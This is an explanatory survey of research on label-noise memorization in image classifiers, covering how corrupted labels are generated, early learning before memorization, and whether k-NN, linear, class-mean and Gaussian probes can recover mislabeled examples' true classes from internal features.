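# Do a neural network's internal features keep the true class after it memorizes a wrong label?

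## What does it mean to memorize a wrong label, and how can the features be checked?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "truck". Neural networks learn this task from a training set of labeled pictures, and some of the labels are usually wrong. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026) cites estimates that wrong labels make up between 8% and 38.5% of real-world datasets. A large network can learn to return nearly every label in its training set, including the wrong ones, which researchers call memorization. Memorization usually makes the network worse at classifying new pictures, but it may not damage every part of the network. Experimenters have fitted simple classifiers to the numbers that such networks compute internally, and these classifiers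 have often returned the correct class for pictures that the network itself gets wrong.

A picture of a cat labeled "dog" is a mislabeled example. Its true label is "cat" and its assigned label is "dog". To classify the picture, the network's first layer computes a list of numbers from the pixels, and each later layer computes a new list from the previous one. The numbers that a hidden layer (any layer between input and output) produces for a picture are the picture's features at that layer. The last hidden layer is called the penultimate layer. The output layer follows it and gives each class a score, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

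One can split a network after any hidden layer. Ketha and Ramaswamy write this as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ turns the picture x into features and g, the readout, turns the features into class scores. If the network has memorized the wrong label "dog" for a cat picture, it outputs "dog", which could happen in two ways. The picture's features may have become those of a dog, or they may still resemble those of other cats while the readout assigns this particular picture to "dog".

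### Spoiling labels on purpose

In a real dataset nobody knows exactly which labels are wrong, so most experiments start with a carefully labeled set and change some of the labels. A common method, used in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016), is to replace each picture's label, with probability p, by one drawn at random from all K classes. This probability is called the corruption degree. Because the draw can return the original label, the share of labels that change is p − p/K, which is 36% for 10 classes and p = 40%. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, give the other values for 10 classes: 18% at p = 20%, 54% at 60%, 72% at 80% and 90% at 100%.

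Of the cats, 64% still carry the label "cat" at p = 40%, and each of the nine wrong classes gets 4%. Even at p = 80%, 28% of the cats are still labeled "cat", against 8% for each wrong class. The true class stays the most common label among cats at every corruption degree below 100%, and a method given only the corrupted labels can use this surplus.

Other papers count noise differently. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) mostly draws the new label from the wrong classes only, so its 40% noise means that 40% of the labels change. The difference matters most when every label is replaced. If every label is certain to be wrong, the label "dog" rules out dog as the picture's true class. A network trained on such labels for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, reached 0.5% accuracy on test digits, far below the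 10% expected from guessing. With labels drawn from all ten classes, it scored 10.1%.

### Networks can fit labels that have no pattern

Zhang and colleagues tested whether networks could fit labels unrelated to the pictures. They trained a small version of Inception, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With every label random, the network reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 9.78% on test pictures. With true labels and the same settings, it scored 85.75% on the test pictures. On ImageNet, which has about a million pictures in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. They had not retuned the training procedure for random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels.

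The networks also fitted every label at intermediate corruption levels on CIFAR-10, and their test error rose steadily with p until it reached 90%, the error rate of random guessing. Zhang and colleagues interpreted this gradual rise as evidence that the networks still captured whatever signal the labels contained while fitting the rest by brute force. The result undercut the classical explanation of why trained models work on new data, which relies on models being too simple to fit arbitrary labels, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as part of an open problem. However, it establishes only what the network outputs for the mislabeled cat, not whether its internal features keep the true class.

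### True labels first, wrong labels later

Before a network memorizes wrong labels, it usually passes through a stage in which its answers are more accurate than its training labels. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 20% to 80% of the labels random. Accuracy on correctly labeled held-out images peaked before training accuracy became high, then fell as the networks fitted the random labels. They concluded that networks learn simple, general patterns first.

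That evidence comes from held-out pictures, but Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) tracked the mislabeled training pictures themselves in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*. They trained a ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise. At each stage of training, they counted how many mislabeled pictures the network gave the true label, the assigned label or some third label. The network gave many of them the true label early in training but later gave them the assigned label.

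Baygorrea and Gomes measured the same progression in a much smaller network trained on MNIST, with 40% of the labels actually wrong. After five epochs (passes through the training set), the network gave the true label for 95.7% of the mislabeled digits. By about epoch 20 it gave the assigned wrong label for half of them, and by epoch 200 for 98%. Accuracy on test digits fell from a peak of 96.5% to 65.9%.

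The gradient, the quantity that tells the training procedure how to change the weights, accounts for this order. In a linear classifier, each training step moves the weights for the class "cat" in the direction

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − qᵢ) xᵢ,

where the sum runs over all n training pictures xᵢ, yᵢ is 1 if the assigned label is "cat" and 0 otherwise, and qᵢ is the classifier's current probability for "cat". At the start qᵢ is about the same for every picture, so all pictures pull with similar force and the correctly labeled majority decides the direction. As the classifier learns what cats look like, qᵢ approaches 1 for the cats with the label "cat", and their pull fades. For our cat with the label "dog", qᵢ also rises, but yᵢ stays at 0, so its pull in the wrong direction grows. Eventually the mislabeled pictures dominate the sum.

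Liu and colleagues prove that both phases occur in a two-class linear classifier when the noise within each class is small and the number of input dimensions is somewhat below the number of training examples. That many dimensions are enough to fit every wrong label individually. The gradient of a deep network contains the same factor, label minus predicted probability. But a linear classifier has no hidden layers, so the theorem explains the timing of the outputs but not what happens to the features.

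Networks often fit true labels before wrong ones, but the order depends on how they are trained. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on modular addition (add two numbers, divide by 113, keep the remainder) with some of the answers wrong. In the first epochs, the networks fitted the wrong answers slightly faster than the right ones, and a three-layer network on MNIST showed a similar order. Both experiments used full-batch training, where each step averages over the entire training set. Liu and Lu argue that wrong labels can then produce a larger signal per example. It is more common to update the weights after each small batch of examples.

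### Measuring memorization at the output

The simple way to measure memorization is to calculate the share of mislabeled pictures for which the network returns the assigned label. This share can overstate memorization. In one experiment, Baygorrea and Gomes gave 40% of the digits in each class the label of the next digit up, so a mislabeled 3 was always labeled 4. After one epoch, the network returned the assigned label for 21% of the mislabeled digits, but it had memorized almost none of them. It had begun to classify some 3s as 4s, whether or not they were mislabeled, and answers of that kind alone would produce a share of 19.4%.

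Their alternative is the dependence between the network's answer and the assigned label once the true class is known. Take only the cats again. If the cats with the label "dog" receive the same mix of answers as all other cats, their individual labels have left no trace in the output, and the measure is 0. If every cat receives exactly its assigned label, the measure is 1. With Y for the true label, Ỹ for the assigned label and Ŷ for the network's answer, the formula is

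I(Ŷ; Ỹ | Y) / H(Ỹ | Y).

The numerator is the conditional mutual information, which is how much the assigned label reduces uncertainty about the answer when the true class is already known. The denominator is the uncertainty about the assigned label given the true class, which is the largest value the numerator can take.

On the training digits, this measure reached 0.86 to 0.94 by the end of training. On test digits with freshly drawn wrong labels, which the network had never seen, it ended between 0.014 and 0.031 when the wrong labels were uniformly random. Baygorrea and Gomes attribute these nonzero values to estimation bias. Under uniformly random noise below 100%, the measure and the plain count rose almost together, with a median rank correlation of 0.993, so the count was a nearly equivalent substitute in older studies that used it under such noise. Both quantities require the true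 labels. The measure is calculated from the network's answers and not its features, so a network can score close to 1 while its features for the mislabeled cat remain those of a cat.

### Probes

Researchers examine the features by freezing the network's weights and training a probe, a separate simple classifier that takes a layer's features as input instead of the picture.

The k-nearest-neighbor probe (k-NN probe) classifies a picture by the most common label among the training pictures with the most similar features. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) uses the 30 training pictures whose features at a chosen layer are closest to those of the picture being tested. It repeats this at several depths, from the raw input to the final class probabilities. If all 30 neighbors of the mislabeled cat are really cats and p = 40%, about 19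 of them carry the label "cat" and about one carries each wrong label. The probe therefore picks "cat" by a wide margin, even though it has no information about which labels are wrong.

Baldock and colleagues found that their accuracies barely changed over a wide range of neighbor counts. But a single neighbor would be a bad choice for a training picture, because the stored picture closest to the cat is the cat itself, labeled "dog". Unless the experimenter removes that picture, the probe will always return the assigned label.

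A linear probe has its own weights. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, describe it as softmax(Wh + b), where h is the list of features, W holds one row of weights per class, and b holds one constant per class. Softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The experimenter adjusts W and b to make the labels in the fitting set as probable as possible, while leaving the network unchanged. The fitting problem is convex, so the procedure cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Alain and Bengio compare such probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network.

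If a linear probe fails to recover the true class, the features may still contain it. The network's output layer is itself a linear classifier on the penultimate features, and in a network that has memorized wrong labels, it already maps those features to the assigned labels. A probe trained long enough on the same features and labels can reach an equivalent solution and classify a cat mislabeled "dog" as a dog.

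High probe accuracy also needs a comparison, because some of what a probe finds may not come from training. When Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a network with random, untrained weights on MNIST, the error on test digits fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. The standard control is the random-initialization baseline, which is the accuracy of the same probe on the same network before any training.

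### Four experiments under one description

The claim that a probe recovers the true class from a network that memorized wrong labels can describe four different experiments. The experimenter can fit the probe with the assigned labels (a noisy-label probe) or with true labels never used to train the network (a clean-label probe), and score it on the mislabeled training examples or on new test examples.

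| Probe fitted with | Scored on | What a high score shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned labels | Mislabeled training examples | The cat's features lie with those of other cats, clearly enough to override its own wrong label | Whether training produced this, or the raw pixels would do as well |
| Assigned labels | New test examples | The features and the corrupted labels together suffice to classify new pictures | What happened to the features of the memorized pictures |
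| True labels | Mislabeled training examples | A simple rule can still tell this cat from a dog, provided the probe was not fitted on the same pictures | Whether anybody could find that rule from the corrupted labels |
| True labels | New test examples | The features still separate the classes in new pictures | What happened to the memorized pictures, and what the corrupted labels alone would reveal |

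The recovery rate is the share of mislabeled training examples for which the probe gives the true label. Ketha and Ramaswamy use the term "latent generalization" for the probe's accuracy on new pictures with true labels, which they compare with the network's own accuracy on those pictures. Latent generalization can be high even when the recovery rate is low. Training never pushed the network to answer "dog" for a new cat, so the new cat's features may indicate its true class even if the memorized cat's features have changed.

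Some papers report a figure that does not match any single row. Ketha and Ramaswamy, in their 2025 paper, score probes against the true labels of the whole training set, where most of the assigned labels may be correct. At p = 40% with ten classes, 36% of the pictures are mislabeled, so a probe that repeated every assigned label would score 64% with a recovery rate of zero. A score of 90% would imply a recovery rate of at least 72%, because the correctly labeled pictures can supply at most 64 of the 90 points, and at least 26 must come from the 36% that are mislabeled.

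For some years, a warning from Alain and Bengio seemed to be a reason not to run such experiments. Soon after the random-label result appeared, they wrote that if probes behaved in the same way, "the probe measurements would be entirely meaningless". They were discussing layers with too many features. A linear probe with more features than training pictures can usually fit any labels, so its accuracy on those pictures can't be used to judge the features. The early layers of the Inception network they studied produce a few million numbers per picture, and they recommended reducing the number of features.

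That narrower worry is valid, but it applies less to a probe trained on noisy labels and scored on mislabeled examples. If such a probe overfitted, it would predict "dog" for the cat mislabeled as a dog, which would lower the recovery rate. Ketha and Ramaswamy read the remark more broadly, as an argument against probing memorized networks at all. They thought it reflected a common assumption that fitting wrong labels changes every layer so much that the true class can't be recovered. In 2025 they tested that assumption against the hypothesis that some layers keep much of the information about the true class but the readout fails to use it.

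## Do a mislabeled example's neighbors in feature space belong to its true class?

To check whether a mislabeled cat still has the features of a cat, we can find the training pictures with the most similar features and see whether they show cats or dogs. Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, ran this check on networks with widths from a few units per layer to hundreds. They wanted to explain double descent, in which the test error falls as a network gets wider, rises to a peak, and then falls again. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, the width at which the network can just fit every training label, and wrong labels raise the peak. They suspected that networks wider than this threshold fit each wrong label in isolation. The mislabeled cat would stay surrounded by correctly labeled cats in feature space, and the network would still classify a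 similar new cat correctly.

### The measure P

For each mislabeled picture, Gu and colleagues compare its penultimate-layer features with those of every correctly labeled training picture. Their measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which ignores the overall size of the features. The k most similar pictures then vote with their labels. P is the share of mislabeled pictures for which the vote gives the true class:

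P = (1/m) Σ [yᵢ = Mᵢ],

where m is the number of mislabeled pictures, yᵢ is the true label of picture i, and Mᵢ is the majority label among its k nearest correctly labeled neighbors. The bracket equals 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they differ. P is therefore a recovery rate, obtained with a k-NN probe that contains only correct labels.

The experiments used three kinds of network, trained with 10% or 20% label noise. Training used neither data augmentation (random changes to the pictures) nor explicit regularization, both of which tend to make memorization harder.

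| Network | Training set | Epochs | P for wide networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer fully connected network | 4,000 MNIST digits | 4,000 | Nearly 100% |
| Five-layer convolutional network (CNN) | 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures | 200 | About 60% |
| ResNet-18 | 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures | 200 | 0% |

On MNIST, P stayed around 70% while the networks approached the threshold, then rose to nearly 100% as test accuracy climbed to 85%. This fits the isolation hypothesis, but MNIST is an easy task. Alain and Bengio's probes did well on it even with an untrained network, so similar digits may lie close together regardless of the training labels.

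The CNN result is harder to interpret. P rose to about 60%, dipped near the threshold, and returned to about 60% in the widest networks. That is far above chance, even though these networks output the wrong labels they were trained on. The other 40% of mislabeled pictures may not have moved toward their assigned class, because a neighbor vote also misclassifies some correctly labeled CIFAR-10 pictures. Gu and colleagues don't report how often that happens. They attribute the lower value to the CNN's more intricate features, which cosine similarity may capture poorly.

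### The ResNet-18 counterexample

ResNet-18 is an 18-layer convolutional network with shortcut connections that carry a layer's input past the layer. Its P rose with width at first, then dropped to zero at the interpolation threshold and stayed there for all wider networks. Gu and colleagues also found that the votes matched the assigned labels. Only correctly labeled pictures can vote, so the cat labeled "dog" had ended up among actual dogs.

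The caption of their ResNet-18 plot contradicts this reading. It says that P on the true labels falls to zero, but then adds that k-NN "predicts all noisy data with their clean labels", which would make P 100%. The added sentence is almost certainly a slip. The main text says that the votes follow the assigned labels, and Gu's (2024) master's thesis, *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent*, presents the same experiments without that sentence and repeats that the features correspond to the incorrect class.

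A P of exactly zero is also slightly odd. The paper counts every redrawn label as noisy, including the tenth that match the original label. If P included those pictures, it could not fall much below 10%, even in a network whose features followed the assigned labels perfectly. Presumably the code excluded them or drew only wrong classes, and neither would change the conclusion for ResNet-18.

Gu and colleagues accept that this result contradicts their hypothesis. They suggest that a ResNet extracts features so well that it also learns the pattern of the wrong labels, and they note that with added noise, their wide CNNs beat the ResNets by 5% in test accuracy. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and their experiments don't isolate the cause, because the two kinds of network differ in depth, shortcut connections and normalization.

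Neural collapse is another possible explanation. *Memorization-Dilation* (Nguyen, Levie and Lienen, 2022) describes how, late in training, the features of all examples in a class tend to shrink toward a single point, while different classes move as far apart as possible. Training uses only the assigned labels, so a complete collapse would place the mislabeled cat at the same point as the dogs, and P would be zero. But Nguyen and colleagues also report evidence that memorizing wrong labels spreads the collapsed classes out again, so P need not be zero. Gu and colleagues did not measure collapse in their ResNets.

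They repeated the MNIST and CNN experiments with more noise, and P became unstable at 40%. The thesis goes up to 60% noise. P still reached about 90% in its wide MNIST networks, but for the CNN at 60% noise, P hardly changed with width. Gu's explanation is that correctly labeled pictures become scarce, so the nearest ones may be too far from the mislabeled picture to be informative about it.

### Which pictures may vote

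P excludes mislabeled pictures from the vote. This shows clearly where a picture lies relative to the true classes, but it can also hide damage to the features. Suppose the cats labeled "dog" have gathered in a small cluster at the edge of the other cats. P excludes the whole cluster from the vote, so the nearest remaining pictures are correctly labeled cats, and every picture in the cluster counts as a success. A vote among all training pictures would return "dog", because most of the nearby pictures have that label.

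A vote among all training pictures can fail in the opposite way. The mislabeled cat may be surrounded by other cats, but if enough of them also have wrong labels, they may outvote the correctly labeled ones. The score is then low because of the neighbors' labels, even though the features place the picture among cats.

Using more neighbors averages out the wrong labels but may bring in other classes, because the added neighbors are farther from the picture. Some methods for handling noisy datasets explicitly assume that neighbors share a true class. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) calls a dataset k-NN clusterable if every example has the same true class as its k nearest neighbors. This condition gets harder to satisfy as k grows, and the paper requires it only for two neighbors. *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model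 to Predict* (2021) relaxes the condition to hold with probability 1 − δₖ, where δₖ depends on k and the quality of the features. The ResNet-18 result indicates that the penultimate features of a network that has memorized wrong labels can violate this assumption for nearly every mislabeled picture.

### Neighbor votes with 60% of the labels wrong

Kong, Li and colleagues (2020) compared several voting pools on the same network in *KNN-enhanced Deep Learning Against Noisy Labels*. They trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 after changing 60% of the labels to wrong ones. For example, 40% of the cat images kept the label "cat", and about 6.7% received each of the nine wrong labels.

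During 120 epochs of training, they tracked how often five methods gave the true label:

- the network's own output;
- a vote among the whole training set, using the assigned labels;
- the same vote, using the true labels;
- a vote among a selected fifth of the training set, using the assigned labels;
- a vote among a fifth of the training set known to have correct labels.

The selected fifth consisted of the pictures in each class with the lowest accumulated loss, meaning those whose assigned labels the network had fitted most easily. Networks usually fit correct labels first, so this selection favors correctly labeled pictures, and about 92% of the chosen labels were correct. The selection can be made without knowing the true labels.

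All five methods lost accuracy late in training as the network fitted the wrong labels. The votes with correct labels lost less than the network's own output. The votes with assigned labels did slightly worse than those with correct labels but still clearly better than the network. Pictures of the same class therefore kept somewhat similar features as the output got worse, and this similarity helped the votes even when most of the labels were wrong.

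This seems to conflict with the zero for ResNet-18, since both networks are ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, but the training procedures differed. Kong and colleagues randomly cropped, flipped and recolored the pictures, and they used weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Both measures work against memorization. Kong and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the true labels, not the share of wrong labels the network had learned to output, so we cannot tell how complete the memorization was. It was certainly harmful, since ordinary training at this noise level ended with 47% test accuracy. The two results would be compatible if a ResNet's features follow the assigned labels only once it has fitted nearly all of them. The late decline in Kong and colleagues' votes suggests this, but neither study tests it.

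Kong and colleagues also varied the number of neighbors from 5 to 1,000. With the selected pool, the number made little difference. With the whole training set, small numbers of neighbors did badly, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose that all five nearest neighbors of a cat are cats and that their labels are independent. At this noise level, "cat" is the most common label among the five only about 63% of the time, with ties broken at random. Among 100 such neighbors, about 40 would be labeled "cat" and about 7 would have each wrong label, so the vote would almost never be wrong. If all the labels were correct, five neighbors would always be enough. With noisy labels, the same features can produce a recovery rate of 63% or nearly 100%, depending on the number of neighbors.

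Features from the early layers mixed the classes together. The last convolutional layer gave the best recovery of the true class, ahead of the fully connected layer that followed it. Kong and colleagues argue that the fully connected layer is too close to the class scores, which training on wrong labels corrupts most directly. If so, studies that use only the layer just before the output will tend to underestimate how much information about the true class the network keeps.

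Their larger aim was to clean the training set. They replaced labels with the results of the votes, trained a new network on the new labels, and repeated this for ten rounds. On CIFAR-10, the version with selected neighbors ended with a "label recovery rate" of 91.3% at 40% noise and 59.9% at 80%. These figures do not describe a network that has memorized its wrong labels, because each round started from new weights and the later rounds used partly corrected labels. It is also unclear from the paper whether the rate covers all training labels or only the wrong ones. If it covers all of them, the recovery rate on the mislabeled pictures could be as low as about 78% at 40% noise, because 60% of the labels were already correct.

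They also tried the method on Clothing1M, a set of one million pictures from shopping websites, sorted into 14 classes. About 38% of the pictures have wrong labels. A network retrained on the corrected labels classified 76.8% of the test pictures correctly, against 68.8% for ordinary training. These figures measure test accuracy, not the share of wrong labels that the method corrected. The network had also been trained on ImageNet beforehand, so its features did not come from the noisy labels alone. The result supports using neighbor votes to deal with naturally occurring label errors, but it does not show where a memorized picture lies in feature space.

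### From the true class to the assigned class, layer by layer

Baldock and colleagues applied the 30-neighbor probe to mislabeled pictures at successive depths through a whole network, whereas Gu and colleagues looked at one layer. They trained VGG16, a convolutional network without shortcut connections, on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels randomized. The probe counted the neighbors' assigned labels as votes, and the true labels were used only to score the results.

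The paper plots separate curves for training pictures with unchanged labels, test pictures, and mislabeled pictures, which are scored once against their original labels and once against their assigned ones. In the earlier layers, the neighbors of mislabeled pictures increasingly voted for the original class. In the later layers, agreement with the original class fell and agreement with the assigned class rose. The curves were nearly identical across five training runs, but the paper gives no numerical values.

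So the features of a cat labeled "dog" are close to those of other cats in earlier layers and close to those of dogs in later layers. The network's answers change in the same order during training, from the true class to the wrong label. Baldock and colleagues also draw this parallel, saying that what a network learns early in training tends to be settled in its early layers.

Near the output, the neighbors' vote must switch to the assigned label. In the networks that Baldock and colleagues trained, a k-NN probe on the final class probabilities differed from the network's prediction for fewer than 1 in 10,000 pictures. If a network outputs "dog" for a mislabeled cat, the cat's neighbors at that point are pictures the network also classifies as dogs. The vote must therefore switch from cat to dog before the last step, though the depth may differ between networks. In Gu and colleagues' ResNet-18,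 it had already switched by the penultimate layer. They did not examine earlier layers, where the cat's neighbors may still have been cats.

The k-NN probe could show where in the network the classes clustered because it was less accurate until they did. When Baldock and colleagues tried a linear probe on VGG16 features, it could separate the whole training set after the first convolution, so it could not show where the clustering happened.

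### Prediction depth

Baldock and colleagues reduced each picture's layer-by-layer votes to one number, the prediction depth. It is the earliest layer from which all the k-NN votes, up to the output, agree with the network's final answer. Suppose the votes for a picture are "bird" at the input, "cat" at layers 1 to 3 and "dog" at layers 4 to 6, and the network outputs "dog". The prediction depth is 4. A typical cat with a correct label may get the vote "cat" at every layer, including the input, which gives a depth of 0.

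Mislabeled training pictures tend to have a large prediction depth, because the network stops predicting their apparent class only in its late layers. But unclear pictures can also have a large depth. To separate these cases, Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture, each time holding out a random tenth of the pictures. They could then compare a picture's depth in networks that had trained on it with its depth in networks that had not.

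A mislabeled picture typically has a small depth when held out, since the network quickly recognizes the class it shows, and a large depth when in the training set. An unclear photograph has a large depth in both cases. The comparison still cannot identify wrong labels with certainty, because a correctly labeled bird that looks like an airplane, such as one flying against a blue sky, produces the same pattern as an airplane labeled "bird". Baldock and colleagues group both under "looks like a different class".

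Baldock and colleagues also found pictures with the reverse pattern, a small depth in training and a large one when held out. On the 100 most extreme cases in CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 was right only 25% of the time when it had not trained on them, while a k-NN probe at its fourth layer was right 98% of the time. Here, too, a middle layer kept the true class that the output lost. But the networks had not memorized these pictures, and they had trained on the original labels. Baldock and colleagues also needed each picture's label to find its depth in training, so the selection would not work for a new picture.

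### Later work on the same networks

Two more recent studies use the networks from Gu and colleagues' experiments, but neither repeats the measurement of P. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (Umar, Tezoh and colleagues, 2025) uses the same CNN design and a similar training schedule. It compares two sets of features by finding each picture's nearest neighbor in one set and checking how that neighbor ranks by distance in the other. The score, called the information imbalance, is near 0 if nearest neighbors in the first set are also close in the second, and near 1 if the two sets are unrelated.

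In Umar and colleagues' very wide CNNs, the penultimate features of a network trained on moderately noisy labels and those of a network trained on correct labels predicted each other almost perfectly. Information was lost between the penultimate layer and the class scores. With noisy labels, neighbors in the penultimate layer were no longer reliable neighbors among the class scores, whereas with correct labels they mostly were. This agrees with Kong and colleagues' finding that features deteriorate most near the output. However, Umar and colleagues did not test a ResNet, and they computed the imbalance on test pictures. Their result therefore shows that the noise left the arrangement of new pictures largely intact, but the mislabeled training pictures could still have moved.

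In *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026) compared a ResNet-18's penultimate features for correctly and wrongly labeled training pictures, using a fixed set of 4,000 from CIFAR-10. They connected pictures whose features lay within a certain distance of each other, gradually increased that distance, and added up how long the loops in the resulting network of connections lasted before they filled in.

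At epoch 10 they detected no difference between the groups. At epoch 50 the total for the mislabeled pictures was 1.29 times that of the correctly labeled ones when 25% of the labels had been selected for redrawing, and 1.37 times at 50%. The difference remained after they corrected for overall feature size. It may come from a wider or differently shaped spread within the classes, since a control that modeled each class as a Gaussian cloud left no detectable difference. Counting loops also doesn't show which class a picture's neighbors belong to.

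At that point the network had memorized few of the wrong labels. It output the assigned label for only 7% to 11% of the mislabeled pictures and still gave the original label for 71% to 79%. The small MNIST networks of Baygorrea and Gomes had passed the halfway point by about epoch 23 at every noise level, so the number of epochs is a poor guide to how much a network has memorized. Sun and colleagues' ResNet-18 at epoch 50 is not comparable to the one for which P fell to zero, but it does show that wrong labels can affect the features of the mislabeled pictures well before the network starts to output those labels.

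## Can a probe fitted only on the corrupted labels find the true class?

A vote among five neighbors can fail because a few of them happen to have wrong labels. Averaging over thousands of pictures removes most of that risk. The simplest probe of this kind computes the mean features of the training pictures under each label and gives a new picture the class with the nearest mean. At p = 80%, most of the pictures labeled "cat" show something else, but their mean can still help tell cats from dogs.

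### How random labels change a class mean

Take ten equally common classes and p = 80%. Of the pictures labeled "cat", 28% are cats and 8% come from each of the other nine classes. Assume that a picture's features depend on its true class but not on its assigned label, so that the cats labeled "dog" have the same kind of features as all other cats. The mean of the pictures labeled "cat" is then

μ′(cat) = 0.2 μ(cat) + 0.8 μ(all),

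where μ(cat) is the mean of the actual cats and μ(all) is the mean of all pictures. The mean for "dog" contains the same 0.8 μ(all), which cancels when we subtract one from the other. For any corruption degree,

μ′(cat) − μ′(dog) = (1 − p) × (μ(cat) − μ(dog)).

At p = 80% the two means are a fifth as far apart as the true means, but the line between them points in the same direction. At p = 100% they coincide and the labels contain no information about the classes. If the true means are all equally far from μ(all), the boundaries between the classes don't move for any p below 100%. Otherwise they shift, enlarging the regions assigned to the classes farther from μ(all).

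*Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) proves the two-class version. If each label flips with probability σ, the weights of the mean classifier are multiplied by 1 − 2σ, and no decision changes as long as σ is below one half. Redrawing a label uniformly from the two classes with probability p flips it with probability p/2, so 1 − 2σ equals 1 − p.

If the new label is always wrong, the factor becomes 1 − rK/(K − 1), where r is the share of labels changed and K is the number of classes. For ten classes, it is zero at r = 90% and −1/9 when every label is wrong. The mean of the pictures labeled "cat" then lies slightly on the opposite side of the overall mean from the cats, so the farthest mean, rather than the nearest, indicates the true class. This is consistent with a result from Baygorrea and Gomes, who trained a network on labels that were all wrong. Its test accuracy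 was 0.5%, but they found that its predictions still carried information about the true class.

The formula describes exact means, but a probe estimates them from a limited number of images. As p rises, the means get closer together, but the random error in each estimate doesn't shrink. MNIST has about 6,000 images per class, while CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, has 500. Probes fitted on noisy labels should therefore fail at a lower p on CIFAR-100, even if the network's features are just as good.

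### Why logistic regression does worse

A logistic-regression probe, the linear probe of Alain and Bengio, also draws straight boundaries between classes, but it is less robust to wrong labels. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) proves that linear classifiers trained with a standard convex loss can fail even when labels flip at random, but the nearest-mean classifier minimizes a loss that such flips don't distort. The paper also shows that strong regularization, which keeps the weights small, makes most standard losses robust.

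The gradient from the early-learning argument, label minus predicted probability, helps explain both results. At the start of fitting, the predicted probability is the same for every picture, so the first step moves the weights for "cat" along μ′(cat) − μ(all), the direction a class-mean probe uses. Later steps depend more on the pictures whose given labels the probe still fails to predict, and many of these are mislabeled. Strong regularization keeps the predicted probabilities close together, so the probe stays near the class means.

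### When the features follow the assigned label

The averaging argument assumes that a mislabeled cat has the features of other cats, but memorization can make that false. If training has given every cat labeled "dog" the features of a real dog, the mean features of the pictures labeled "dog" are those of real dogs. The probe can still classify new cats correctly, but its recovery rate on the mislabeled cats is zero.

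Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, found something close to this extreme. They took a small vision transformer and a ConvNeXt, both already trained on ImageNet, and trained them for 40 more epochs on datasets with human, web or random label errors. By the end, the networks had fitted 99–100% of the wrong labels. For each mislabeled picture, Li and colleagues then found the class whose mean was nearest in the final features, excluding the assigned class. In the 19 settings with known true classes, the nearest class was the true one for only 0% to 8% of the mislabeled pictures. Every CIFAR-10 setting was below the 11% expected from guessing.

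In one setting, crowd workers had mislabeled 39.4% of the CIFAR-10 pictures examined. After two epochs, almost the same share, 39.2%, lay closer to the mean of another class than to that of their assigned label. After 40 epochs, only 2.9% did. A vote among ten neighbors also missed most of the wrong labels by then, disagreeing with the assigned label for only 9.0% of the pictures.

Class means still worked when Li and colleagues applied them to gradients. For each picture, they computed how training would change the weights in the network's last four blocks to fit the assigned label better. They kept only the relative size of each change and averaged these patterns by assigned label. They then compared each mislabeled picture's pattern with the averages for every class except its assigned one. The most similar average belonged to the true class for 39% to 93% of the mislabeled pictures, with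 a median of 73%. The gradient for a layer depends on that layer's inputs, and Li and colleagues argue that memorization changes the inputs to earlier blocks less than it changes the final features. The method recovers many true classes using only the trained network, the pictures and the corrupted labels, but it is not a probe of a single layer, because computing the gradient also uses the assigned label and all the later weights.

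Natural label errors break the assumption in another way. People are more likely to label a cat "dog" if it looks like a dog, so the cats labeled "dog" are not a random sample of cats, even before the network trains on the labels.

### A Gaussian readout in place of the output layer

If the class means survive, one can replace the network's output layer with a classifier built from them. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels*, did this for networks that had already finished training on noisy labels. They model the penultimate features of each class as a Gaussian cloud with its own mean μ(c) and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. For a picture with features x, and with all classes equally common, class c gets the score

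μ(c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ x − ½ μ(c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ(c).

This is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which amounts to picking the class with the nearest mean after scaling down directions in which features vary a lot within a class. On a ResNet-34, Lee and colleagues got better results with this scaling than with ordinary distances to the class means. The score is linear in x, so the new classifier differs from the output layer it replaces only in its weights.

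Lee and colleagues then tried to keep mislabeled pictures out of the estimates. Among the pictures labeled "cat", they looked for a subset of slightly more than half whose features were packed most tightly, as measured by the determinant of the covariance matrix. An exact search would take far too long, so they started with a random subset, computed its mean and covariance, kept the pictures closest to that mean, and repeated this once. The method should work if the real cats form a compact cluster and the mislabeled pictures lie scattered around it. They saw such a pattern in a two-dimensional map of a network's features at 20% noise.

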